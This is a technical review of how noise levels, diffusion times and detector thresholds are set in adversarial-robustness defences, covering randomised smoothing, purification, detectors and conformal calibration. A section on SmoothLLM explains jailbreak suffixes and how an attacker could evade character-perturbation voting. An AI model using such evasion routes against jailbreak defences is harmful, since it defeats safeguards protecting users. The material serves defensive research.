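Theory does exclude some values of σ. With 100,000 samples, σ must be above r/3.81 to certify a radius r, so a radius of 1 requires at least 0.26. This bound reveals an error in the 2019 paper. Its summary lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5, which cannot certify any radius above 1.91. In the paper's detailed results, the 19% is for σ = 1.

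The bound sets no upper limit on σ, and the measurements don't supply a general rule for one. In the 2019 results on CIFAR-10, doubling σ made no difference to certified accuracy at a radius of about twice the smaller σ; 0.5 and 1.0 both gave 22% at a radius of 1. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 still gave higher certified accuracy than σ = 1 at a radius of 1.5, which is three times the smaller σ. A rule fitted to CIFAR-10 would therefore have chosen too much noise for ImageNet at that radius.

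### Large images and ℓ∞ budgets

The certificate measures perturbations in ℓ2, but many attack budgets use ℓ∞. An attacker who can change each of d numbers by ε can make a change of length ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius R covers an ℓ∞ budget of R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a budget of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and 8/255 requires 1.74.

This conversion works tolerably for small budgets and badly for large ones. The newer system certifies 57% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, while the best certified-training method that Mao and colleagues retrained certifies 64% at 2/255. At a radius of 1.75, the newer system certifies only 7%, even at σ = 1, while interval bound propagation certifies 35% at 8/255. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples needs a σ of at least 3.2, more than three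 times the whole brightness range.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for ℓₖ norms with k above 2, the noise must grow with the input dimension d if the certificate has to hold for every network. For an ℓ∞ budget, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixels. For finite k above 2, it must grow in proportion to d^(1−2/k), which is √d for ℓ4. For ℓ2, the variance per pixel can stay constant.

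The proof relies on the fact that for any visible difference between two noise distributions, some network can detect it. For the vote to be safe, the noise must therefore look nearly the same before and after the attacker's shift, so its spread in that direction must be at least proportional to the length of the shift. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows shifts of length ε√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions. Variances along perpendicular directions add, by Pythagoras' theorem, so the total variance must be at least proportional to d·(ε√d)² = ε²d², or ε²d per pixel.

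Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is almost optimal. This refers to the growth with d, because the constants leave plenty of room. If the winner leads the runner-up by a share h, their bound on the average variance per pixel is

ε²·d·(1 − h) / (800·h²)

For ε = 8/255, h = 0.5 and a 224-by-224 colour image, the theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.61. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 18 with two classes, about 30 times as much, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better distribution for images of this size. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) also find that Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d among distributions that treat every pixel independently and alike.

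More noise also does less damage if the extra pixels carry little new information. By the scaling rule for higher resolution, an image with 16 times as many pixels can take four times the σ, or 16 times the variance. An ℓ∞ budget requires the variance to grow at the same rate, so simply enlarging an image doesn't make it harder to certify. The growth with d is an obstacle when the classifier needs fine detail that the noise destroys.

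### Choosing σ for each image

The best σ varies from image to image. Sun and colleagues give the example of one image that has a certified radius of 1.6 at σ = 0.5 but none at 0.25 or 1.0, and another whose radius is between 0.3 and 0.4 at all three. Any single σ is a compromise between such images, so a natural alternative is to have a program choose σ based on the input.

That choice can invalidate the certificate, because the proof compares two clouds of the same width. The earlier classifier, which returns label A between −1 and 1, shows how. At the input 0 with σ = 0.5, 95% of the noisy copies get label A, which gives a radius of about 0.84. If the program chooses σ = 0.5 for inputs below 0.1 and σ = 2 from 0.1 upwards, only 38% of the copies at 0.1 fall between −1 and 1, so the vote goes to label B. A shift of 0.1 therefore changes the prediction, even though it is within the supposedly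 certified radius.

According to Sun and colleagues, some earlier methods avoided this by storing each tested input with its σ and reusing that σ for later inputs nearby. The answer to an input then depends on earlier inputs, and the system can't process inputs in parallel. Another approach needs no storage, but σ can vary only so slowly that the choice has little effect. A third, which they call Multiscale, tries several fixed noise levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate, even when a smaller σ would give a larger radius. Without a further correction, picking the largest radius from several certificates for the same image would also raise the risk of error above α.

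### Certifying the choice of σ

Sun and colleagues certify that the noise level σ stays constant near the input. They train a second network, the variance estimator, to choose σ from a short list, and apply randomised smoothing to this network too. Its classes are the noise levels, so its certificate gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the chosen σ. A smoothed classifier then labels the input using that σ and has its own certified radius. The final certificate uses the smaller of the two radii.

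For example, suppose the estimator uses noise of standard deviation 1.0 and chooses σ = 0.5 with a share of at least 70%. Its choice is then certified for perturbations of length up to 0.52. If the classifier gives the winning label a share of at least 90% at σ = 0.5, its radius is 0.64. The final radius is still 0.52, because a perturbation of length 0.6 could change σ, and the classifier's certificate would no longer apply.

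Either certificate can be wrong, so the failure probabilities add up. Sun and colleagues allow 0.0005 for each to keep the total at 0.001. This barely reduces the certified radius, which falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 with 100,000 samples, σ = 1 and 99% of the copies in agreement.

The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the fixed noise levels and the two adaptive methods. Both adaptive methods choose from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

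| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Dual smoothing improves on Multiscale by 6.1 points at a radius of 0.5 and by 5.7 points at 0.75, which Sun and colleagues report as relative improvements of 15.6% and 20.0%. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even though only the two adaptive methods had extra training to fit their components to the noise.

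The results on ImageNet are similar. A fixed σ of 0.5 led dual smoothing by 0.4 to 4.4 points at radii up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1 led by 7 points at a radius of 2. Dual smoothing is useful when one system must provide certificates at both small and large radii. A designer who knows the attacker's budget would do better to tune a single σ for that budget.

The extra network also takes time. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples took 22.6 seconds on one GPU, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first had to find the best σ for each training image by certifying it at every noise level on the list. They found that they could use 99% fewer samples in this step than in final certification with little loss. The whole training process took about 20 GPU hours on CIFAR-10 and 5,900 on ImageNet, and the ImageNet figure includes that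 saving.

The designer still has to choose the list of noise levels by trial. With the CIFAR-10 classifier left unchanged, Sun and colleagues measured these certified accuracies:

| Noise levels on the list | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5 | 48.4% | 25.9% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25, 1.0 | 40.6% | 17.2% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
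| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 35.0% | 15.7% | 7.0% | 3.0% |

Adding 0.75 to the list of three noise levels lowered accuracy at every radius. A longer list should allow the noise to fit each image better, but it also makes the estimator's choice harder to certify. The estimator also adds settings, including its own noise level and the weight of a training penalty that makes its choices more consistent under noise.

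### Different noise for each pixel

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, vary the noise across the pixels of an image. An image's corners often matter less than its centre, so they may tolerate more noise. If pixel i has noise level σᵢ, dividing each pixel by its own σᵢ gives every pixel noise of standard deviation 1, and the ordinary theorem applies. In the original units, the vote is safe for every perturbation with

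√( Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

This region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. With two pixels, noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0 and Φ⁻¹(p) = 2, the vote is safe against a change of up to 0.5 in the first pixel alone or up to 2 in the second alone. The certified radius is the smaller of these, 0.5, because an attacker can choose to change only the first pixel. Hong and colleagues also report a measure based on the ellipsoid's volume. This measure is 1.0 here, but it does not guarantee safety against every perturbation of that length.

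The noise levels can follow a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre, a pattern learned for the whole dataset, or a pattern that a network generates for each image. On CIFAR-10, the per-image method reached a certified accuracy of 65% at a radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet, it reached 38% at a radius of 3.5, compared with 19%. Generating the noise pattern added about 0.3 seconds to a 27-second certification.

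Hong and colleagues object that earlier input-dependent methods risk using different noise for the clean and perturbed inputs, and need storage to prevent this. Dual smoothing addresses this objection by certifying that the noise stays the same. Hong and colleagues' per-image version instead generates the noise from the clean input, and their proof keeps that noise fixed for every perturbed version.

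That solves the problem in theory, but a deployed system receives only the perturbed image. The generator would have to work from that image and could produce different noise. The certificate therefore applies to a classifier that the defender cannot run without the clean image.

This can make the certified accuracy meaningless, because the generator may also add a fixed offset to each pixel. Suppose the generator contains an ordinary, undefended classifier and encodes the predicted label in the offset. The smoothed network could then read the label from the offset alone. All noisy copies would then get the same label, and the certificate would reach the largest radius the samples allow. An attacker could still change the label by fooling the generator. Hong and colleagues don't show that their generator works this way, but they observe that it produces large offsets. Without a certificate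 for the generator, high certified accuracy is weak evidence of robustness.

The fixed and dataset-wide patterns don't have this problem, since they use the same noise for every input. They greatly increased the volume-based measure in some tests but improved certified accuracy at a given radius only modestly, and the fixed pattern lowered that accuracy on CIFAR-10.

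## Can theory set noise and step counts in defences without a certificate?

Randomised smoothing gets its certificate by classifying thousands of noisy copies of an input and counting the votes. Defences that need less computation add noise once, or clean the input before an ordinary network classifies it, and offer no guarantee about the final prediction. Some designers of these defences still use theorems to choose the noise level or the number of cleaning steps. A theorem reduces tuning only if its constants are easier to choose than the setting itself.

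### Limits on random weights

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, multiply the values entering a network's first convolutional layer by random weights. Each weight is

W = μ + σ·z

where z is a new draw from a standard normal distribution every time the network runs. Training adjusts μ and σ along with the rest of the network. An attacker computes gradients with one draw, and the network then classifies the perturbed image with another. The attack should work less well if the gradients for the two draws point in different directions. Ma and colleagues use this idea to derive a lower limit on the total noise, which is the sum of all the σ values, and they derive an upper limit from accuracy on clean images.

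For the lower limit, they note that the gradient of a multiplication is the weight itself. If the later layers respond almost identically to both draws, the similarity of the gradients depends mainly on the cosine between the two sets of weights, W₁ and W₂. Ma and colleagues want this cosine to stay below a small threshold with probability at least Φ(a), where a is a negative number that the designer picks. Their condition is

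sum of σ ≥ (sum of μ − e) / ( |a| · sum of |W₁| )

where e is a small number that depends on the threshold. They simplify the right-hand side to 1/|a|. In their tests |a| is 0.001, so the lower limit is 1,000.

The promised probability is a poor guide to a:

| Constant \|a\| | Promised probability | Lower limit on total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.0% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 49.96% | 1,000 |

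A hundredfold change in the noise limit moves the probability by four percentage points, so a designer can't use a target probability to decide how much noise to add. Ma and colleagues say that |a| controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and gradient similarity.

Meeting the condition doesn't always give the stated probability either. Suppose there are 1,024 weights, each with μ = 1 and σ = 1, so the total noise is 1,024, which is above the limit. But the products of paired weights average 1 and the squared weights average 2, so the cosine between two draws is about 0.5 and almost never comes near zero. In Ma and colleagues' measurements, 45.6% of draws met the threshold on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on CIFAR-100, slightly less than the stated 49.96%, and none did without a lower limit.

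The paper derives the upper limit by following the noise through the later layers to the output. It requires the output for one draw to exceed the output for another by less than a chosen tolerance, with probability at least Φ(b/√2). The resulting limit is inversely proportional to b. With b = 0.01, the limit is about 2,400 and the probability is 50.3%. This barely constrains the noise, because the first of two random outputs is lower than the second half the time at any noise level. Setting b = 1 would raise the probability to 76% but cut the upper limit to 24, far below the lower limit of 1,000. A larger tolerance could restore the range, but the tolerance is another constant the designer has to choose.

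Ma and colleagues tested the method with adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | Clean | One-step attack | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| Trained without limits | 83.64% | 58.93% | 54.59% | 54.99% |
| Fixed at the lower limit | 82.62% | 65.18% | 67.75% | 72.03% |
| Trained within the limits | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |

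Fixed noise accounts for 24.3 of the 25.9 points gained under AutoAttack, and training the noise adds 1.5. Within the limits, the amount of noise matters little. Under PGD, accuracy with fixed noise was 67.75% at the lower limit, 67.50% in the middle and 66.06% at the upper limit. The location matters much more. Moving the noise from the first layer's input to its output lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 59.1%, and the designer can't use the limits to choose the location.

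The table also gives a reason to doubt the gain. Without noise, stronger attacks do more damage, as they should. With noise at or above the lower limit, the order reverses. A single step does more damage than 20 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack does the least, which suggests that the noise is disrupting the attacks. A fair test of a random defence needs attacks that average over noise draws, but in the published test procedure the attacker keeps one draw for the whole attack. The 73.56% may therefore largely measure how poorly a perturbation made for one draw carries over to the next. The lower limit is designed to cause this poor carry-over, so the theory and the test share the same weakness.

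### Letting training choose the noise

When Ma and colleagues removed the limits, training reduced σ almost to zero. He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, had met the same problem. They add noise to the weights of every layer and let gradient descent learn its size:

noisy weight = weight + k·η

Here η is normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and k is a noise scale that the whole layer shares. A network with 20 layers has 20 such scales. Trying every combination of five values per scale would take about 10¹⁴ training runs, so learning the scales is attractive.

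Ordinary training tends to remove the noise. If a noiseless prediction misses by r and noise with scale k adds a random error with variance k²v, the expected squared error is r² + k²v, which is lowest at k = 0. In He and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training shrank all 20 noise scales from 0.25 to less than 0.01, and PGD fooled the network on every image.

Some of the noise remained after adversarial training. Its scale ended at 0.146 in the first layer and 0.771 in the fifth, but below 0.01 in most of the later ones. The network had 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 45.9% under PGD. He and colleagues report improvements over plain adversarial training of 1.1% on clean images and 6.8% on perturbed ones. These results depended on including the noise while generating the perturbations. When they left it out, one scale grew to 5.856 and accuracy under PGD dropped to 18.1%.

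This method sets the noise by minimising an objective instead of using a bound, but the designer still chooses the starting value, the weights on clean and perturbed images (0.5 each) and the attack used in training. Gradient descent keeps noise if it lowers the loss under that attack, whether by making the network more robust or by making the attack's gradients less useful. He et al. argue that a defence that only hides its gradients should lose clean accuracy, while theirs gains some. That is encouraging, but noise could both improve the network and hide its gradients, so an averaged attack is still the better check.

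### Noise combined with a filter

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adds Gaussian noise to an image and then smooths it with a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted towards those of similar colour, which preserves edges.

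Their theory concerns the shape of the region of perturbations that fool the network. A filter shrinks any deviation from a natural image, so it defeats perturbations that only just fit within the budget. The filter fails if a thin filament of the region reaches close to the original image. Random noise easily moves an input out of a thin filament but may leave it inside a large ball. Using both should therefore stop more attacks than either alone.

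To set the noise level from this theory, a designer would need the volume of the region. The filter's limit also requires the curvature of the decision boundary and the smallest factor by which the filter shrinks a deviation. Stalder and colleagues don't give measured values for any of these. For noise alone, their bound on the probability that an attack survives is

1 − 2Φ( −ρ / (σ√d) )

where ρ is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region, σ is the noise level per pixel value and d is the number of values in the image.

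This formula treats the length of the noise as a single normally distributed number. For a CIFAR-10 image, however, the length is nearly always within 4% of σ√d, so the noise almost always falls outside a ball with a noticeably smaller radius and almost never falls outside one with a noticeably larger radius. If ρ is 1.5 times σ√d, the formula limits the attack's success rate to 87%, but the attack would actually succeed nearly every time.

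Even with this corrected, the theory gives too little noise. A budget of 8/255 allows perturbations up to 1.74 long, so a ball that fits inside it has a radius of at most 1.74. A noise variance of about 0.001 is enough to escape such a ball. Stalder and colleagues used 0.032, over 30 times as much, and many attacks still succeeded, probably because their derivation assumes an isolated ball, whereas a real decision boundary continues outside the budget. If the boundary is flat around a perturbed image, Gaussian noise moves the image back to the correct side less than half the time.

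They chose the variance and the filter settings in a sensitivity study under a one-step attack. The theory also could not decide whether to apply the noise or the filter first, so they tested both orders. These are the accuracies of an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10:

| Preprocessing | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | Attack averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
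| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |

The results here support the prediction that the two defences complement each other. Under the averaged attack, combining them gained 18.7 points, more than the 12.8-point sum of their separate gains. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, however, noise alone did about as well as the combination, and filtering first was slightly better, though by no more than the variation between runs.

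Stalder and colleagues also added the preprocessing to adversarially trained networks. On the smallest network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.3% to 67.2%, but an averaged version of AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 62.4%, removing more than half the gain. The largest network scored 74.3% under AutoAttack, ahead of the previous best of 73.7%, and 73.0% under the averaged version. Some of the improvement remains under the averaged attack, so the noise does more than disrupt the gradients that the attack uses.

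### How long should a purifier diffuse?

The diffusion time t* in purification has better theory behind it, because the forward process is simple Gaussian noise. Nie and colleagues prove two results about it. One is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images never increases as the diffusion adds noise. This divergence measures how easily the two distributions can be told apart, and is zero when they are identical.

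*LoRID* (2024) gives a short proof that the divergence can't rise when diffusion runs in discrete steps. The divergence after t steps equals the divergence after t + 1 steps plus any extra information the less noisy image provides once the noisier one is known, and that extra information can't be negative. The proof doesn't give the rate of change. The theorem would also hold for a process that destroyed every image completely, and *NADD* notes that it doesn't guarantee that the purified image belongs to the original class.

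The other result limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one. With high probability, the distance is at most

‖δ‖ + C·√(e^(2γ) − 1) + γ·S

where δ is the perturbation, γ is a quantity that grows with t*, C is slightly more than √(2d) and S depends on the largest correction the denoiser can make. Both added terms are zero at t* = 0, so the bound is lowest when the defence does nothing. For a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, the middle term is about 14 with the usual noise schedule, eight times the length of the largest perturbation within 8/255. One reason for the looseness is that the formula adds the denoiser's correction as a further error, although the correction is supposed to remove the noise.

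The trade-off arises because the divergence result supports diffusing for as long as possible, while the distance bound supports not diffusing at all. The two results can't be used to find the best time in between, because one concerns a divergence between distributions and the other a distance between images, and neither theorem relates these quantities to accuracy.

A direct calculation can supply the missing rate. Diffusion turns an image x into c·x + √(1 − c²)·noise, where c falls from 1 towards 0. Dividing by c leaves the original image plus noise of level s = √(1 − c²)/c, so choosing t* amounts to choosing a noise level. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ then shifts the noisy cloud by that length, and it can change the probability of any label by at most

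2Φ( ‖δ‖ / (2s) ) − 1

whatever the denoiser and classifier do afterwards. With the usual schedule and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this gives:

| Time t* | Strength of the image, c | Noise level s (pixels from 0 to 1) | Largest possible loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.17 | 100 points |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.62 | 84 points |
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.71 | 39 points |
| 0.7 | 8% | 5.91 | 12 points |

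The noise masks the perturbation well enough for a useful guarantee only when it almost erases the image. Nie and colleagues used a diffusion time of 0.1, where the calculation does not rule out an attack that fools the classifier on every image. Any robustness at that setting has to come from the particular denoiser and classifier, and the designer can only measure it by testing them.

### The times that worked in practice

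On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. In their main tests, they used 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks. Their description of the sweep reverses these best values, probably by mistake, because they also say that stronger perturbations need more time and that the ℓ2 attack was the weakest, which fits the main tests. Defending against an attack that slightly bends the image required 0.15.

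Moving from 0.075 to 0.1 raised accuracy under an attack designed for random purifiers from 77.4% to 81.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. Later attacks lowered the measured robustness of diffusion purifiers by 30 points or more, which is much larger than either of these differences.

For photographs of faces, Nie and colleagues used times t* of 0.4 and 0.5. The scaling rule for image resolution happens to predict a similar value. The face images are 256 pixels wide, eight times as wide as CIFAR-10 images, so they should tolerate eight times the noise, which raises t* from 0.1 to about 0.46. But for ImageNet, where the diffusion model also works on images 256 pixels wide, they used only 0.15. Deciding whether someone wears glasses requires less detail than telling a thousand classes apart, and a rule based only on resolution doesn't account for that difference.

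The diffusion time needed also depends on the kind of diffusion. The usual process shrinks the image while adding noise, whereas a variance-exploding process only adds noise. *Purify++* (2023) proves that, when clean and attacked data are close together, the necessary time is proportional to the gap between them for the variance-exploding process and to the square of the gap for the usual one. A designer can't calculate the time from this without the constants. In the paper's MNIST experiment, though, the variance-exploding process gave similar robustness at nearly every diffusion time, and its results were better than the best from the usual process. If this held on harder data, choosing a process that is insensitive to t* would help a designer more than a formula for t*.

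### A different setting for every image

A single time or step count must work for both lightly and heavily perturbed images. In *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) estimated how much could be gained by choosing separately for each image. Their defence, anisotropic diffusion, blurs an image a little at each step and blurs less across edges. Despite its name, it does not use a generative model.

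In one experiment, 39,156 ImageNet photographs were attacked with PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.01, and each was smoothed for up to 30 steps. Using the same number of steps for every image gave at best 72.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when an image counted as recovered if any number of steps gave the correct label. With a budget of 0.05, it rose from 55.5% to 70.1%.

These gains of 11.4 and 14.6 points are upper limits, because choosing the best count this way requires knowing the correct label. The method also counts images that are classified correctly by chance. If an image's predicted label changed at random at every step and was right 10% of the time, it would be right at least once in 30 steps with probability 96%. Actual predictions change less erratically, but some of the 83.6% may still be due to chance.

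The attacks in this experiment also targeted the network without its smoothing. As Tang and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps from 1 to 100, accuracy with smoothing first fell and then recovered. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could stop at the step count where accuracy was lowest, or include the smoothing in the attack.

More recent methods try to set the noise without using the label. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) estimates how far each input is from the distribution of clean images and uses a longer diffusion time for inputs that are further away. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) argues that adding the same noise everywhere makes it hard to both remove the perturbation and keep the content, so it varies the noise between regions of an image.

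If a rule adds less noise to inputs that look clean, an attacker can reduce the noise by making a perturbed input look clean. Unless the choice of noise level is certified, as it is in dual smoothing, the purifier has to be tested against attacks that target both the estimate that sets the noise and the classifier.

In *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020) address a different problem, how to choose a step count without tuning it to a known attack. Their defence rebuilds each image from scratch with a small network trained on that image alone. The network needs enough steps to recover the image's content, but running more than that wastes time. They add Gaussian noise to training images and find the step count at which accuracy on the rebuilt images levels off.

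On photographs of flowers, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps for Gaussian noise and for two kinds of attack, which supports using random noise instead of adversarial examples to choose the step count. The same procedure gave 600 steps on ImageNet. This is still tuning, but it needs no adversarial examples, and one count serves the whole dataset. But Li and colleagues tested only attackers who were unaware of the defence, so the substitution may fail when an attacker can shape the perturbation to survive rebuilding. Rebuilding one image takes about 30 seconds, so averaging over many runs is slow for both attackers and anyone evaluating the defence.

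### Voting over altered text prompts

Random changes can also help defend chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks work by adding a string of odd characters to the request. SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses.

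Suppose that the changes neutralise the attack in each copy independently with probability p. With five copies, the vote succeeds if at least three are safe, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.8, this is 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942. With 11 copies, it would be 0.988. A designer who knows p can therefore calculate how many copies they need for any target.

The difficulty is in justifying p = 0.8. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack string always stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. For a string of 20 characters, each changed with probability 10%, p then depends heavily on k:

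| Changes needed to stop the attack, k | One copy is safe | Majority of five is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 32.3% | 19.5% |

If p is below one half, adding copies makes the vote worse. The designer could raise the share of changed characters instead, but this also makes harmless prompts harder for the model to understand.

No theorem gives the value of k for a real language model. A successor certificate from 2025 drops the assumption that k changes always stop an attack. It allows some probability that the attack survives, and estimates that probability from measured attacks. This is more realistic, but the estimate applies only to attacks like those measured. An attacker who knows the defence can search for a string that still works after many changes, or ask for the forbidden answer in ordinary sentences that remain understandable with a few misspellings.

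## How should a decision threshold be set?

A detector rejects every input that scores above its decision threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs. Designers usually start by choosing an acceptable rate for these false alarms. For a rate of 1%, they run the detector on clean inputs and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed.

### The settings behind a score

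Yu and colleagues' detector rejects an image if any of three scores is too high. It has at least ten settings, two for its noise check and four for each of the two checks that count attack steps. Yu and colleagues chose a noise level that barely changed the predictions on natural images. For the search towards a chosen class, they chose settings that let most natural images reach a decision boundary.

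Different combinations of thresholds for the three checks can give the same total false-alarm rate. If the checks made independent mistakes, thresholds that each reject 7.2% of natural images would give about 20% false alarms in total. Thresholds that reject 18.4%, 1% and 1% would give the same total, but an attacker would find the last two checks much easier to pass.

Combining the checks helped in the original tests on ImageNet, where the attack tried to evade all three. The share of perturbed images caught depended on the attack's settings. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the noise check alone caught at least 6.6%, the step count towards a chosen class at least 20.5%, and the step count towards any other class at least 0.1%. Together they caught at least 49%, because images that passed the noise check tended to need too many steps. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combined checks caught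 at least 26.4%.

These results did not hold up against a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues started with a perturbed image that the network confidently misclassified, then searched along the straight line between it and the original. They moved towards the original if a point passed the noise check but lay too far from a boundary, and away from the original if the point was too sensitive to noise. This search usually found an image that passed every check. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the perturbed images.

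Tramèr and colleagues also found that the detector's code left out the sign function in PGD, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. That size can be 10⁻⁵ or less when the network is confident, and as large as 1 near a boundary. The step count was therefore a poor measure of distance, and they think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD. A false-alarm rate measured on natural images can't reveal such a problem, because a threshold can have the intended rate even if the score is badly designed.

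### A guaranteed false-alarm rate

Suppose a designer scores 999 clean inputs that were not used to build the detector, and sets the threshold at the 990th smallest score. The detector will then reject a new clean input with probability at most 1%, whatever model produces the scores.

This follows from ranking the new input's score together with the other 999. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every order of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten largest, which has probability 10/1,000, or 1%. Tied scores can only lower this probability.

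For n calibration inputs and a target rate α, the conformal threshold is the score whose rank, from lowest to highest, is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A target of 1% requires at least 99 calibration inputs, because with fewer the rank would exceed the number of scores.

The correction from n to n + 1 matters when the calibration set is small. With 100 clean inputs, a designer might set the threshold at the 99th smallest score, because only 1% of the scores exceed it. A new clean input would score above that threshold with probability 2/101, or almost 2%. The conformal rule uses the largest of the 100 scores instead, which lowers this probability to 1/101.

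Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared thresholds tuned on a validation set with conformal thresholds from 2,000 legitimate emails. Three language models scored emails for phishing and spam, and the target false-alarm rate was 1%:

| Model | Distinct scores | Tuned: false alarms | Tuned: caught | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
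| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds met the target for all three models, but with its threshold GPT-4o missed many unwanted emails. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so many emails shared a score and the threshold could move only in large jumps. In a separate test, Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three runs. This raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share of unwanted emails caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, while false alarms stayed at about 0.5%.

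The 1% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 independent inputs and no ties, the actual rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With 99 inputs, the rate exceeds 3% for about 5% of sets. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

A designer may prefer a limit that holds for the particular threshold they have chosen. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives one for m independent calibration inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate is at most

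q + √( log(2/δ) / (2m) )

where q is the target rate. For q = 1%, m = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the limit is 5.3%. This is loose because the proof covers every possible threshold at once. An exact calculation for the conformal threshold with 999 inputs gives a limit of about 1.6% at the same level of confidence.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover attacks

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but sets no minimum detection rate. A detector that ignores its input and draws a random score satisfies the guarantee, and it rejects 1% of clean inputs and 1% of attacks.

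Calibrating on attacks as well would not solve the problem. The proof requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, but an attacker chooses the input after the threshold is fixed and can search for one with a low score. Such a search can make detection worse than chance. Feature Squeezing, for example, is a detector that simplifies an image in several ways and measures how much the prediction changes. In Yu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it caught 73.7% of attacks that were not designed to evade it, at 10% false alarms. When PGD attacks were also designed to keep the detector's score low, it caught 0.3% at 20% false alarms, while rejecting 20% of inputs at random would have caught about 20% of attacks.

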